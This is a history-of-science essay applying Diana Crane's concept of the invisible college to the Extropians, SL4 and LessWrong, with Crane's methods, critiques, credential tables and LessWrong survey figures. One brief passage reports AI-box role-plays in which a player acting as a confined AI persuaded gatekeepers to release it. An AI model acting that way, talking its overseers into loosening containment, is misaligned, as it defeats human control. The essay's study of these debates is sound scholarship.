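# Were the Extropians, SL4 and LessWrong an invisible college? Diana Crane's concept and the amateur online networks that discussed AI risk

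## The term "invisible college" and the three online circles

An invisible college is an informal network of researchers, usually at different institutions, who work on related problems and share their ideas directly with one another. The sociologist Diana Crane gave the term its standard meaning in her book *Invisible Colleges* (1972). From the 1990s onwards, much of the early discussion of AI risk (the danger that machines more capable than people might harm or displace them) took place on the Extropians and SL4 email lists and the web forum LessWrong. The people who wrote there lived far apart, argued largely outside journals and universities, and discussed ideas that academic researchers later took up. These groups look much like Crane's networks, but how closely they match depends on the definition of the term, which has changed over time.

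### From Boyle to Crane

The phrase "invisible college" comes from the seventeenth century, when the chemist Robert Boyle used it in letters of 1646 and 1647 for a group of acquaintances who shared an interest in natural philosophy, the science of the day. The group had no building or charter. Later writers linked it to the founding of the Royal Society in London in 1660, though historians still disagree about whom Boyle meant and how directly the group led to the Society.

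Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, revived the phrase in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Scientists and papers had multiplied so fast that nobody could keep up with a whole field, and he argued that researchers coped by forming groups of up to about a hundred, the most that personal relationships could handle. The central passage, reproduced in *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012), describes how members send one another preprints (papers not yet in print) and even "pre-preprints" of results they expect to have soon. They travel a circuit of research centres and summer schools, so that within a few years "everybody who is anybody has worked with everybody else". They are loyal to the group before their employer, and in return they get news early and gain prestige, or what Price called "status in the form of approbation from his peers". Selection was part of the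 idea from the start, since the group deals with the flood of papers by "reducing a large group to a small select one".

Two years later Price (1965) looked for such groups in citation records. He found that recent papers cite one another in clumps, and he estimated that a typical clump represented about 100 authors, which would put a college at roughly 50 to 200 people. Price claimed only that these clumps often matched an invisible college. His caution was justified, because two scientists can cite the same papers for years without exchanging a letter.

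Crane took up this difficulty. In *How Scientists Communicate*, Crane (1989) recalled that Price brought her and several other researchers together for a small conference in his Yale office to encourage sociological work on the subject. They wanted to find out whether scientists in an area talked to one another and formed groups "in some meaningful sense of the word", or simply read each other's work.

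Crane uses "invisible college" to mean the informal communication network of productive scientists that links separate groups of collaborators within a research area. A research area is smaller than a discipline and consists of related problems on which a limited number of scientists publish.

Crane's book also gives a looser definition, which Harvey quotes beside the stricter one. Under it, some of the people working in an area make up an invisible college if they are in regular contact with one another. This version omits the word "productive" and the separate groups of collaborators, so many more networks would qualify. Neither definition depends much on subject matter. Crane wrote that the early studies dealt with how scientists communicate and much less with what they communicate, so an outlandish-sounding topic does not disqualify a network. She also called her model "highly speculative",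 an attempt to guess the general features of scientific growth from very limited data.

### The Extropians list

The first of the three circles grew up around the magazine *Extropy*. Max More and Tom Morrow published its first issue in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Bostrom wrote as a participant, having co-founded a sister organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, in 1998. More and Morrow used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. More's philosophy, extropianism, was a branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. At first it had a clear libertarian flavour.

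The institute ran conferences, but Bostrom thinks its mailing list was perhaps more important. In the 1970s and 1980s, enthusiasts for life extension, space colonies and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) had mostly kept to separate organisations, and the list brought them into one discussion. Many people first came across transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. Bostrom names the computer scientist Hal Finney, the economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, then a student in Sweden, among the more thoughtful regulars.

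The list's starting date is harder to document than the institute's. It is usually given as 1991, but the public archive goes back only to 1996. In June 1999 a subscriber named Harvey Newstrom explained the gap. He said the early list had admitted only paying members, had forbidden them to copy posts to outsiders, and had kept no archive in its first days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then nineteen and later founded the other two circles, reacted with horror in *Re: Nextropians* (1999) and compared the loss to the burning of a library.

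Subscribers took their main idea about AI from older writers. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In September 1998 the list spent two weeks discussing Vinge's claim, and Vinge took part. A selection of fifteen posts by eight writers survives (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). On 7 September, Finney asked whether people could understand posthumans at all, starting from the "attractive analogy" that posthumans would be to people as people are to far simpler creatures. If the analogy holds, nobody alive can predict how posthumans would treat human beings,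 let alone bargain with them. The discussion did not yet amount to a worked-out warning about AI, and the participants disagreed about the premise.

### SL4

Yudkowsky valued the Extropians list but thought it did too little. In April 1999 he announced a restricted list for people he called Singularitarians. In the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he called the Extropians list the new list's "original parent" and reported three repeated complaints about it: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. Members of the new list were to help bring about the Singularity, the transformation that would follow superhuman intelligence, "as fast as possible". The rules excluded the question of whether a future was desirable in principle, which left almost no room to discuss the dangers of AI.

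This list evidently launched on Sunday 11 April 1999. Its charter gives the date as Sunday 11 March, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology of the organisation that Yudkowsky later co-founded, repeats 11 March. But the announcement went out on Monday 5 April and asked subscribers not to post until 11 April, which was a Sunday.

SL4, short for Shock Level Four, followed within a year. Timelines dates its first email to 6 February 2000, and the archive is consistent with that, since Greg A (2000) replied to a message that another subscriber had sent to the list on 12 March. An early subscriber's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, traces the name to posts in which Yudkowsky argued that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" above what they already know. Level four held the most shocking ideas,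 and the list was for people who could discuss them calmly. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics. The same message announced the list's first live chat, on a server that the Extropy Institute had lent, so the split from the parent list was evidently friendly.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Its declared purpose was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI, meaning one whose goals would be good for people. According to the memoir, the big question on SL4 was whether artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth of human ability, would be safe or dangerous by default, and Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous.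 This recollection probably simplifies the history. The 1999 charter shows a founder in a hurry, and according to Timelines, Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2000 and 2003, during SL4's early years, and came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

Yudkowsky also used role-play to test a common reply to fears about AI, that its makers could keep it sealed off from the world. On 8 March 2002 he played a confined AI in a conversation with Nathan Russell, who played the gatekeeper and let the AI out. Two other gatekeepers did the same in July 2002 and August 2005. Three role-plays with volunteers prove little about real confinement, and the players kept the conversations private, so outsiders could not judge what had persuaded the gatekeepers.

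An exchange of 15 June 2006 is closer to ordinary academic argument. Yudkowsky had circulated drafts of two papers, one on AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) and one on biases in human judgement. In the first, Yudkowsky criticised a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to give machines good values by training them on labelled examples and rewarding the right behaviour (supervised learning and reinforcement). Yudkowsky argued that any machine trained this way might learn something that fits its training but differs from what its trainers meant, and that Hibbard could not escape the problem by appealing to some unspecified "different algorithm". Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem, and copied the reply to three other lists, including the successor of the Extropians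 list. The drafts later became chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, so subscribers were arguing over the material about two years before the book came out.

### LessWrong

The third circle began as an attempt to find better recruits. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to write a book about rationality that would attract them. Part of what became that book first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson started in November 2006. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote about errors in human judgement there, and in November and December 2008 they debated how suddenly AI might overtake people.

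Hanson and Yudkowsky's posts were later collected in a book. Yudkowsky argued that a single system able to improve its own design might quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world, a scenario both called "foom". Hanson, reasoning from the history of economic growth, expected improvements to come from many competing parties who borrow from one another, so that no single project would get so far ahead. They disagreed partly about method. Hanson defended abstractions that economists had already tested on past cases, and Yudkowsky doubted that these would apply to an unprecedented event.

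In February 2009 Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, a forum where readers could write their own posts, and added his essays from Overcoming Bias. He finished the series, which readers call the Sequences, that April. The forum's subject was rationality in general, but it was openly connected with AI. Timelines quotes the institute's own account of 2009, which describes LessWrong as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation at the time).

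The forum also published arguments against its founder. On 11 May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell published a long post there explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. He argued, among other things, that the institute had neglected the difference between an AI that pursues goals in the world and a tool that analyses a question and leaves the action to its user. If developers could build powerful tools of this kind, the case for the institute's plan would be much weaker.

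### Grounds for and against the label

Much in this history fits Price's description. Yudkowsky announced a draft paper on SL4 in April 2002 and sent round two more in 2006, as Price's scientists did with their preprints. Members were scattered, and *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* describes live chat bringing people together while everyone was still "spread out". Some of them also met at conferences. Their ideas spread too, and in December 2009 the third edition of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI for the first time and cited Yudkowsky. Bostrom, himself an insider, judged in 2005 that the best of the email discussions were in some respects far ahead of printed books and journals, though he conceded that the quality of the posts varied, "putting it mildly".

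The three circles spread the idea of an intelligence explosion but did not originate it, since I. J. Good had published it decades before SL4 existed. This does not necessarily count against calling them an invisible college, because Crane studied how knowledge spreads.

The first reason to doubt that the three circles were an invisible college is that their members wrote mostly emails and posts and few journal papers. Crane's colleges exist inside research areas, which scientists create by publishing on shared problems, and in the 1990s there was hardly any academic literature on AI risk. Treating the circles as a college that formed before its research area would stretch her definition.

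Membership raises a separate doubt. Price described a select group of people whose peers already respected them, whereas anyone with an internet connection could join LessWrong. The older lists were less open, since the Extropians list once charged for entry and Yudkowsky personally approved each subscriber to the Singularitarian list of 1999. He openly preferred millionaires and was willing to scrutinize their dedication less. Both lists selected their members, but hardly in the way Price described.

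Harvey objects that terms such as "research area" and "research leader" are so loose that an analyst can fit almost any field to them in hindsight, and that the approach doesn't explain how invisible colleges form or enforce their norms. If Harvey is right, a group's resemblance to Price's description is weak evidence that it is an invisible college, and anyone applying the label to the three circles has to start from what Crane counted.

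## Crane's questionnaires and publication counts

Crane used lists of the people who had published on a subject, and questionnaires in which those people named the colleagues they talked to, worked with and learned from. Her best-known subjects were rural sociologists who studied how new farming methods spread. Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross began this line of work at Iowa State University with a study of how farmers took up hybrid seed corn. *The Origins and Development of the Diffusion of Innovations Paradigm* (Valente and Rogers 1995) describes the researchers who continued it in the 1950s and 1960s as "an invisible college of midwestern rural sociological researchers". Everett Rogers had worked in the field himself, so at least one of the people the label describes accepted it.

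### The 1969 study

It was not obvious that these researchers formed a group. They worked far apart, most had written only one or two papers on the subject, and nobody could say exactly where the research area ended. In *Social Structure in a Group of Scientists* (1969), Crane proposed two tests, either of which would show some social organisation. The first is whether authors in the area have more ties with one another than with scientists who have not published in it. The second is whether some authors take part much more than others, because a group with a centre and a margin is more than a set of people with a common interest.

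Crane sent her questionnaire by post, and everyone whose answers she used had published in the area. According to *Diana Crane* (2011), a blog post that summarises the article, she asked about ties that included informal communication, joint publication, thesis supervision and intellectual influence. These ties differ a good deal in strength. A student usually sees a thesis director for years, but a researcher can name as an influence somebody known only from print. A tie of influence therefore does not show whether two scientists ever spoke, which was the question Price's small conference at Yale was meant to answer.

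Crane then sorted the authors by how many papers they had published in the area and by whether they were still working in it. The blog post gives these counts:

| Papers in the area | Still working in the area | Had left the area |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | 8 high producers | none |
| 4 to 10 | 11 medium producers | 9 defectors |
| Fewer than 4 | 33 aspirants | 86 transients |

The five groups total 147 people. Harvey, quoting a 2003 dissertation by Robin Teigland, puts the number of rural sociology authors in Crane's research at 221. Perhaps about two-thirds of them returned the questionnaire, which would explain the gap, but the blog post gives no response rate and its figures are second-hand.

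If the counts are right, very few people sustained the area. Eight of the 147 had written more than ten papers, and none of the eight had left. Four-fifths of the whole group had written fewer than four, and most of those had moved on to other things. Price had expected this kind of lopsided output, and his square-root rule quantifies it.

The rural sociologists failed the first of Crane's tests on a simple count of ties. They chose scientists outside the area about as often as they chose one another, with 49 per cent of choices going to insiders and 51 per cent to outsiders, according to the blog post. But the insiders who received choices numbered a couple of hundred at most, while the choices of outsiders were spread thinly over the rest of science. According to *Diana Crane*, only one outsider received more than ten choices, and apparently about 84 per cent of them received no more than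 two. So no group of outsiders could shape the field as its own leading members did. This is a reasonable defence of the idea that the group existed, though it relies on how ties cluster instead of how many stay inside.

Crane's results on participation were clearer. The high producers had close links with one another and with outsiders, while one of the less productive groups had few links with either. High and medium producers also chose members of their own groups more than the aspirants did, and people in the other groups often chose the high producers. Some of these ties were formal. The high producers had written papers with many members of the area and supervised the theses of many others, and their students often became high producers. The people at the centre therefore also had the best connections elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a closed group.

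### Indirect ties

Direct choices are only part of a network, because people also pass on what they learn from others. To trace these longer routes, Crane borrowed a method from the sociologist James Coleman. Four people are enough to show how it works. Suppose that B and C each name A as an influence, that D names C, and that A names nobody. Put the people who choose in the rows and the people they choose in the columns, and write 1 for a choice and 0 for none:

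| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

D has no direct tie to A, but multiplying the table by itself finds indirect ties. To get the new entry for D and A, we multiply D's row (0, 0, 1, 0) and A's column (0, 1, 1, 0) position by position and add the results: 0×0 + 0×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 1. This entry counts the two-step routes from D to A, and there is one because D chose C and C chose A. Every other entry in the squared table is 0. Multiplying by the original table again would count three-step routes, but this example has none.

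Four people who can each name three others can make twelve choices. The original table has three, and the squared table adds a fourth link, so everyone else now has a tie to A. If A dropped out, only D's choice of C would remain, whereas the other three would still form a single network if B dropped out. Crane found that the high producers were in A's position. A tie with one or more of them brought less productive scientists into a large network of influence and communication, even when those scientists had few ties with one another.

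The method has limits that matter for applying it to an email list. A 1 in the squared table shows only that a route exists, and D may never have heard of A. If each of 147 people named five colleagues, one person could in principle reach 5 people in one step, 25 more in two and 125 more in three, which is enough to cover the whole group. Almost any set of people who name a handful of colleagues will therefore look well connected after a few multiplications. Crane's finding is interesting because the routes ran through the high producers in particular. Missing answers also distort the table. If C had not returned the questionnaire, the link from D to A would disappear although nobody's relationships had changed.

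Crane compared the result to a "social circle", Charles Kadushin's term for a loose network of people brought together by shared interests. Each member knows a few of the others but never all of them. The sociologist Daryl Chubin, who compiled a bibliography of more than 300 items on research communities, preferred Kadushin's term to Crane's. His *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (1985) repeats a list of the features of such circles: they have no clear boundary, formal leader, or instituted structures or norms, their members interact partly through others, and they tend to form around an existing structure. An email list is more formal in some of these respects than the networks Kadushin and Crane described, since it has a roll of subscribers and an owner who can remove them.

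### The book and the growth curve

In *Invisible Colleges*, Crane compared the rural sociologists with 102 mathematicians who had published on finite groups, a topic in algebra. In each research area, a few scientists had recruited and influenced many of the others. The two subjects have almost nothing in common, which gave her some reason to think the pattern was general. She suggested that agreement on a paradigm, Thomas Kuhn's word for a shared model of a field's problems and how to solve them, "may emerge from a small group of scientists" who pass it on. Teigland's summary adds that members have strong ties inside the college and weaker ones to people in other fields, and that a scientist's place in the network affects how soon he or she hears of new work.

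The book's boldest claim concerns the speed at which a field grows. Price had argued that scientific literature follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that begins slowly, climbs steeply and then levels off. Crane offered a social explanation. She attributed logistic growth to "the exploitation of intellectual innovations by a particular type of social community", meaning an invisible college. The usual formula for such growth is

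new authors per year = r × N × (1 − N/K)

where N is the number of authors so far, K is the ceiling and r is the rate at which existing authors draw in new ones when nearly everyone is still available. Suppose that the ceiling is 200 and r is 0.5. With 10 authors in the field, about 5 more arrive in a year. With 100 authors, 25 arrive. With 190, the figure is back to about 5, because hardly anyone remains to recruit. If researchers did not influence one another, newcomers would arrive at a roughly steady rate, and the graph would be a straight line. As Harvey explains, this is the contrast that Crane drew: fields with little personal contact grow linearly.

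Crane had some evidence for the mechanism as well as the shape. *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer, 1969) covered every publication over 25 years in one problem area of sociology, apparently the same one. About a third of the area's innovations appeared when only 5 per cent of its eventual authors had published. The most widely used innovations seemed to spread by personal influence, through a steadily expanding network of adopters, and an innovation needed the backing of highly visible scientists to acquire such a network. In the last decade of the period, both the production and the acceptance of new ideas declined, which Crane read as a sign of growing resistance. Her account of the sociologists was much like their own account of farmers, in which somebody tries a new thing early, the neighbours copy it, and eventually few people are left to persuade.

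Warren Hagstrom, a sociologist of science who reviewed the book, thought the theory "simple, too simple in fact". Chubin quotes his main statistical complaint, that straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of Crane's graphs just as well as the logistic curve did. This is a serious objection, because the shape of the curve was supposed to reveal the social process behind it. The shapes are hard to tell apart because logistic growth is almost exactly exponential while N is small compared with K, when the last term of the formula is close to 1, and the curve is close to a straight line around the middle. An observer can identify the S only after growth has slowed, so the curve is of little use for judging a young field.

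Even if publication counts followed a clear S-curve, the cause would be uncertain. According to Valente and Rogers, rural sociologists lost interest in diffusion research by the late 1960s partly because they thought most of the interesting questions had been answered. Crane's model predicts that kind of exhaustion. But they also lost support for the work because American farms were producing too much, and nobody needed to know how to get farmers to adopt better methods faster. Crane's model doesn't cover the farm economy, and publication counts would flatten in the same way whichever cause mattered more.

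Hagstrom also had a reservation about Crane's suggestion that networks of this kind are necessary for scientific growth. He pointed out that weakly organised areas might simply be very young or very old, or might lack a settled place in their discipline. AI risk in the 1990s was both young and without a settled place in computer science, so a loose network among the people who discussed it would be weak evidence for or against Crane's account.

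### Colleges and schools

Crane used the word "school" for something close to the opposite of an invisible college. In her account, members of a school accept a leader's system of ideas uncritically, resist outside influence and avoid having outsiders judge their work. A school can do this by founding its own journal, so that referees from other areas never see its papers. Her example was the followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, a group David Krantz had studied, though she said only that they had "some of the characteristics" of a school. In a footnote she compared schools to religious sects, which break away from a church to stress some neglected point of doctrine and quickly expel members who deviate from it.

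Crane expected schools to form in the social sciences, the humanities and technology, where researchers often lack an agreed paradigm and have long disputes over theory. She thought schools slow science down because each keeps its knowledge to itself. The leaders of an invisible college, by contrast, bring in ideas from other research areas, and Crane thought that this openness "plays an essential role in the process of innovation".

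The contrast is a matter of degree, because Crane also wrote that "some degree of closure is necessary". Researchers who read entirely different things cannot build on one another's results. Knowledge can accumulate when a core of journals and leading scientists repeats certain ideas often enough for everyone interested to hear them. A healthy research area is therefore partly closed, and a school is a group that has become too closed. Crane gave no figure for how much closure is too much. The closest thing to a benchmark is the 49 to 51 split among the rural sociologists, but it comes from a single group.

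A table of choices is not enough to tell the two types apart. In the example with four people, A could be a generous organiser whose work everyone finds useful, or a guru whose followers repeat whatever he tells them, and the table would be the same. An observer also needs to know whether A takes ideas from people outside the group, and what happens to D when D disagrees with A. Crane's high producers had many outside links, which is the best evidence in her data that they were not running a school. For LessWrong, which grew up around one man's essays, outside influences and the treatment of dissent matter more than the shape of the network.

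### What the counts leave out

Crane defined a research area before she measured anything, and her critics criticized this step. According to Chubin, the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar asked in effect what counts as a meaningful slice of the literature. A specialty has no natural edge, so the analyst has to draw one, and its position partly determines the growth curve and who belongs to the core. For example, a sociologist might have written five papers on how farmers adopt new methods and seven on how doctors adopt new drugs. This person is a medium producer if the research area is farming, but a high producer, with twelve papers, if the area is the spread of innovations in general. Chubin adds that authors who look central may gain further prestige as a result, while readers ignore those at the edge, so an arbitrary line can create a real difference in reputation.

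Gilbert and Woolgar also wrote a 1975 article with Michael Mulkay that described research networks as overlapping groups with changing members and no firm boundary. Crane seems not to have taken this as an attack, since in 1989 she wrote that later studies had "for the most part" borne out her book and cited only this article as evidence. She could fairly accept that networks have blurred edges, because she had already compared them to Kadushin's circles. But blurred edges weaken her counts, because comparing insiders with outsiders means little if a small shift in the boundary turns one into the other. The problem is at least as bad for the Extropians, SL4 and LessWrong. Much of LessWrong concerns errors of reasoning, and an analyst who leaves those posts out of "AI risk" will find a much smaller network, possibly with different people at the centre.

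Other critics wanted more about the scientists' ideas. Hagstrom complained that the book contained "almost nothing about the intellectual content or the personalities" in the areas it covered, and Chubin counted only about a dozen works on the sociology of knowledge among its 181 references. Crane's method leaves out the content of ideas, so it would find an invisible college even among people who were all mistaken, provided that they published a lot and named one another. Whether the Extropians or SL4 fit her description is therefore a separate question from whether their fears about AI were justified.

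Harvey makes a related criticism about legitimation, the process by which scientists come to accept a claim as knowledge. He argues that the theory treats any idea that has circulated within the college as accepted science. Crane could perhaps justify this shortcut for rural sociologists and mathematicians, because journal referees would later review most of what they circulated. It is much harder to justify for messages on an open forum. Harvey also notes that researchers who look for ideas crossing from one area to another see only the successful transfers, and miss the ideas that somebody offered but nobody took up. An account of online discussion that picks out the ideas academics later adopted has the same fault.

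Leah Lievrouw, a communication researcher, made a more basic complaint in 1990. An invisible college is supposed to consist of informal contact, but most people who studied invisible colleges inferred that contact from formal products such as papers, citations and joint authorship. Lievrouw proposed defining an invisible college as a set of informal communication relations among scholars who share a particular interest or goal. Her complaint applies only in part to Crane's work, since Crane's questionnaire asked directly about informal communication. It applies more strongly to Crane's growth curves, which rest entirely on publications.

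Alesia Zuccala tried to reconcile the two approaches in 2006. She defined an invisible college as a group whose members share an interest in a subject specialty, often publish on it, communicate formally and informally, and work towards important goals in the subject, although they may belong to distant institutions. She advised researchers to study the specialty and the people together with the setting in which they use information.

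Whether the three circles count as invisible colleges depends largely on which definition is used. Under Lievrouw's, an email list whose subscribers want to make AI safe could qualify easily if its members count as scholars. Zuccala's also requires members to publish fairly often. Crane's is the strictest, since it includes only the productive scientists. Crane also had different evidence. She could find her authors' papers in any good library, but their conversations had not been preserved, so she had to ask about them by post. SL4's subscribers left an archive of their conversations but few papers.

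The idea can also fail an empirical test, which partly answers Harvey's charge that an analyst can fit it to anything. West and Hoerr (1985), in *Communication and Work Patterns among Productive Scholars in Psycho-Educational Research*, identified 62 prolific educational researchers by counting articles in ten years of one leading journal and twenty years of another. They asked these scholars who had influenced their research and with whom they often discussed it, and combined the answers with citation data. They found that the invisible college hypothesis "was not robustly supported".

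West and Hoerr chose people by their output in two broad journals, and prolific authors in educational research may work on unrelated problems. Crane's claim was about a single research area, where a few leading scientists tie the less productive majority together, and a sample of only leading scientists cannot show whether they do that. Still, if productive researchers naturally sought each other out, some sign of it should have appeared among these 62. The result suggests that high output in the same broad field does not guarantee a network, so researchers have to look for the ties themselves.

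Crane noted in 1989 that the model deals with change over time, but the empirical studies behind it took place "at a single point in time". A questionnaire from the 1960s shows who was connected to whom at that moment, but not whether good connections made the high producers productive or whether they gained those connections because so many people had read their papers. The 25 years of publications she studied help a little, since they show the order in which authors took up an idea, but they don't show who was talking to whom in the early years. The three circles' message archives do show this, with dates, so in this respect they offer better evidence than Crane had.

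### Criteria drawn from Crane

Crane did not publish a checklist, and the one below separates what she tried to measure from what she could take for granted in the people she studied. The items that she measured are these:

1. Members publish on a shared set of problems, and a few of them publish far more than the others.
2. Members have ties with one another: they discuss their work, write together, supervise one another or name one another as influences. These ties need not outnumber the ties with outsiders, but they should cluster on particular insiders more than on any outsider.
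3. The most productive members connect the rest, so that the network would fall apart without them.
4. Members differ in how far they take part. A small core stays for years, and most people contribute a little and leave.
5. Members take ideas from other research areas. Crane measured this through the choices of outsiders. Her contrast with schools adds that members also accept outside judgement of their work and tolerate disagreement with their leaders.
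6. New ideas spread through personal influence. Crane also expected the number of authors to follow an S-shaped curve, but in view of Hagstrom's objection the curve is weak evidence either way.

Rural sociologists and mathematicians both worked within the ordinary institutions of academic science. Since none of these institutions was missing in either group, Crane could not tell whether an invisible college can do without them:

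7. Members hold posts at universities or research institutes, which pay them to work on the problems and give them colleagues, students and money to travel.
8. Members publish in journals, where editors and referees from outside the immediate group decide what to admit.
9. New members arrive through graduate training, and usually learn what counts as a good question from a supervisor who already works in the area.

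## Member surveys and biographies as evidence of credentials

Crane's study included scientists who had published in a research area. She did not require a degree, although most rural sociologists and mathematicians of the 1960s presumably had one. The claim that the Extropians, SL4 and LessWrong were largely uncredentialed is about research degrees and research posts, which a person can hold without having written anything on the subject under discussion. Yudkowsky has no degree, but by 2006 he had written more about AI risk than almost any professor of computer science. Whether members of the three circles held degrees or posts is therefore a separate question from whether they had published on the subject.

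### Prominent members of the Extropians and SL4

The evidence for the two older lists consists mostly of biographies, which exist only for the better-known participants. Biographies also mislead if they are used to credit people with positions they gained later. Bostrom, who became a professor at Oxford, was still a doctoral student when the Extropians discussed Vinge's claim in September 1998. The table below therefore describes each list's participants as of a single month: September 1998 for the Extropians, June 2006 for SL4 (when Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued over the draft papers) and May 2012 for LessWrong (when Karnofsky published his criticism of the institute). Bostrom records that Sandberg was a neuroscience student in the late 1990s and that Natasha Vita-More, later the Extropy Institute's president, was an artist and designer. The other details are standard biographical facts.

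| Participant | Date | Highest degree at the time | Post at the time | Writing on advanced AI by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max More | 1998 | PhD, philosophy (1995) | Head of the Extropy Institute | Essays in *Extropy* |
| Robin Hanson | 1998 | PhD, social science (1997) | Postdoctoral fellow in health policy, Berkeley | Essay on copied minds in *Extropy* (1994) |
| Nick Bostrom | 1998 | Master's, computational neuroscience | Doctoral student, London School of Economics | Journal article on when superintelligence might arrive (1998) |
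| Anders Sandberg | 1998 | No doctorate until 2003 | Student in Sweden | Nothing in journals |
| Hal Finney | 1998 | Bachelor's, engineering (1979) | Programmer of encryption software | Nothing in journals |
| Vernor Vinge | 1998 | PhD, mathematics (1971) | Teacher at San Diego State University | Paper on the Singularity (1993) |
| Natasha Vita-More | 1998 | No doctorate until 2012 | Artist and designer | Nothing in journals |
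| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1998 | None | None | Self-published essay (1996) |
| Ben Goertzel | 2006 | PhD, mathematics (1989) | Head of a small AI company | Several books on AI, from 1993 |
| Bill Hibbard | 2006 | PhD, computer science (1995) | Career scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison | Book on superintelligent machines (2002) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2006 | None | Research fellow at his own institute | Book-length report from the institute (2001), two draft chapters |
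| Holden Karnofsky | 2012 | Bachelor's (2003) | Co-head of GiveWell | Nothing in journals |

Five of these eleven people had doctorates at the time, and Bostrom and Sandberg were working towards theirs. None of the five doctorates was in AI. Hibbard's came closest, but his research dealt mainly with software for displaying weather and other scientific data. Only Hanson, Vinge and Hibbard held university posts, and none of those posts was for work on AI risk.

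The last column puts the same people in a different order. Max More had a doctorate but had published nothing on AI in a journal, while Yudkowsky had written a long technical report by 2006. Most of this writing appeared without outside refereeing, in the Extropians' own magazine, on personal websites or through the institute. A list of authors drawn from the academic literature in 1998, following Crane's method, might have included Vinge and Bostrom but almost nobody else on the mailing list. Probably nobody in the table had written enough papers to count as one of Crane's high producers.

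A list of famous names is biased towards people who later succeeded. In January 2026 More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online to debate the future of AI, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) called them icons of a movement born on the Extropians list. Its writer, who is openly transhumanist, is probably right that the four were influential around 2000, but people remember their posts partly because of what the four did afterwards. Most of the authors Crane counted were transients who wrote little and moved on. Their equivalents on the Extropians list posted for a year or two and left no biography. Even Bostrom's short list of thoughtful regulars includes Alexander Chislenko, who died in 2000 and so had no later career to make him well known.

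This bias probably makes the lists' members look better educated than they were, since an academic career is a common way to become known. Yudkowsky's fame may have the opposite effect. He is the best-known member of all three circles, and a reader who knows only that he has no degree may assume the same of everyone who wrote to him.

Some members with degrees evidently thought at the time that the mailing lists did not give their ideas enough academic standing. Bostrom says that he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association partly to make transhumanism "academically respectable" and free it from the "cultishness" that some critics saw in its earlier gatherings. The association published a scholarly online journal. In 2001 a sociologist, a philosopher and Bostrom, who was then teaching at Yale, met to reorganise the association.

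### The LessWrong surveys

The blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, ran the first survey of LessWrong's members in 2009, the forum's first year. *Survey Results* (2009) gives the answers of 166 people, whose average age was 27. It reports no degrees or occupations, although one reader remarked that most of the respondents seemed to work in computing or engineering. The earliest degree figures come from *2011 Survey Results* (2011). The table compares them with those from 2023 and 2024, combining categories where the surveys divided them more finely.

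| | 2011 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,090 | 558 | 279 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 60.5% | 69.5% | 70.4% |
| Doctorate | 6.0% | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| Teaching in academia | 4.4% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Students | 43.1% | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| Computing, including AI | 37.5% | 56.5% | 57.7% |
| AI alone | 3.9% | 15.6% | 15.4% |

The 2011 percentages are shares of all respondents, and the later ones are shares of those who answered the question. Researchers sometimes give 67.3 per cent as the proportion of graduates in 2023, but that figure leaves out twelve people with medical, law or other professional degrees.

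Respondents became better educated over these years partly because they got older. The median age rose from 25 in 2011 to 31 in 2024, and many of the 418 respondents without a degree in 2011 were presumably still studying for one. University teachers were rare throughout, but the share of respondents working in AI roughly quadrupled. Some of them may have worked on safety, but the question did not distinguish them from the rest of the industry.

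Another survey closed in January 2026, and its organiser planned to publish an analysis later that month. In *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, he compares Americans in general with readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's current blog, and treats those readers as a reasonable stand-in for "the rationalist community". He chose this source for its size, as almost 6,000 people answered the blog's 2024 survey. According to *2022 Survey Results*, 88 of LessWrong's 186 respondents that year had also taken the blog's survey. But a reader of a general-interest blog may never have discussed AI risk with anyone, so the larger sample would be weaker evidence about an invisible college.

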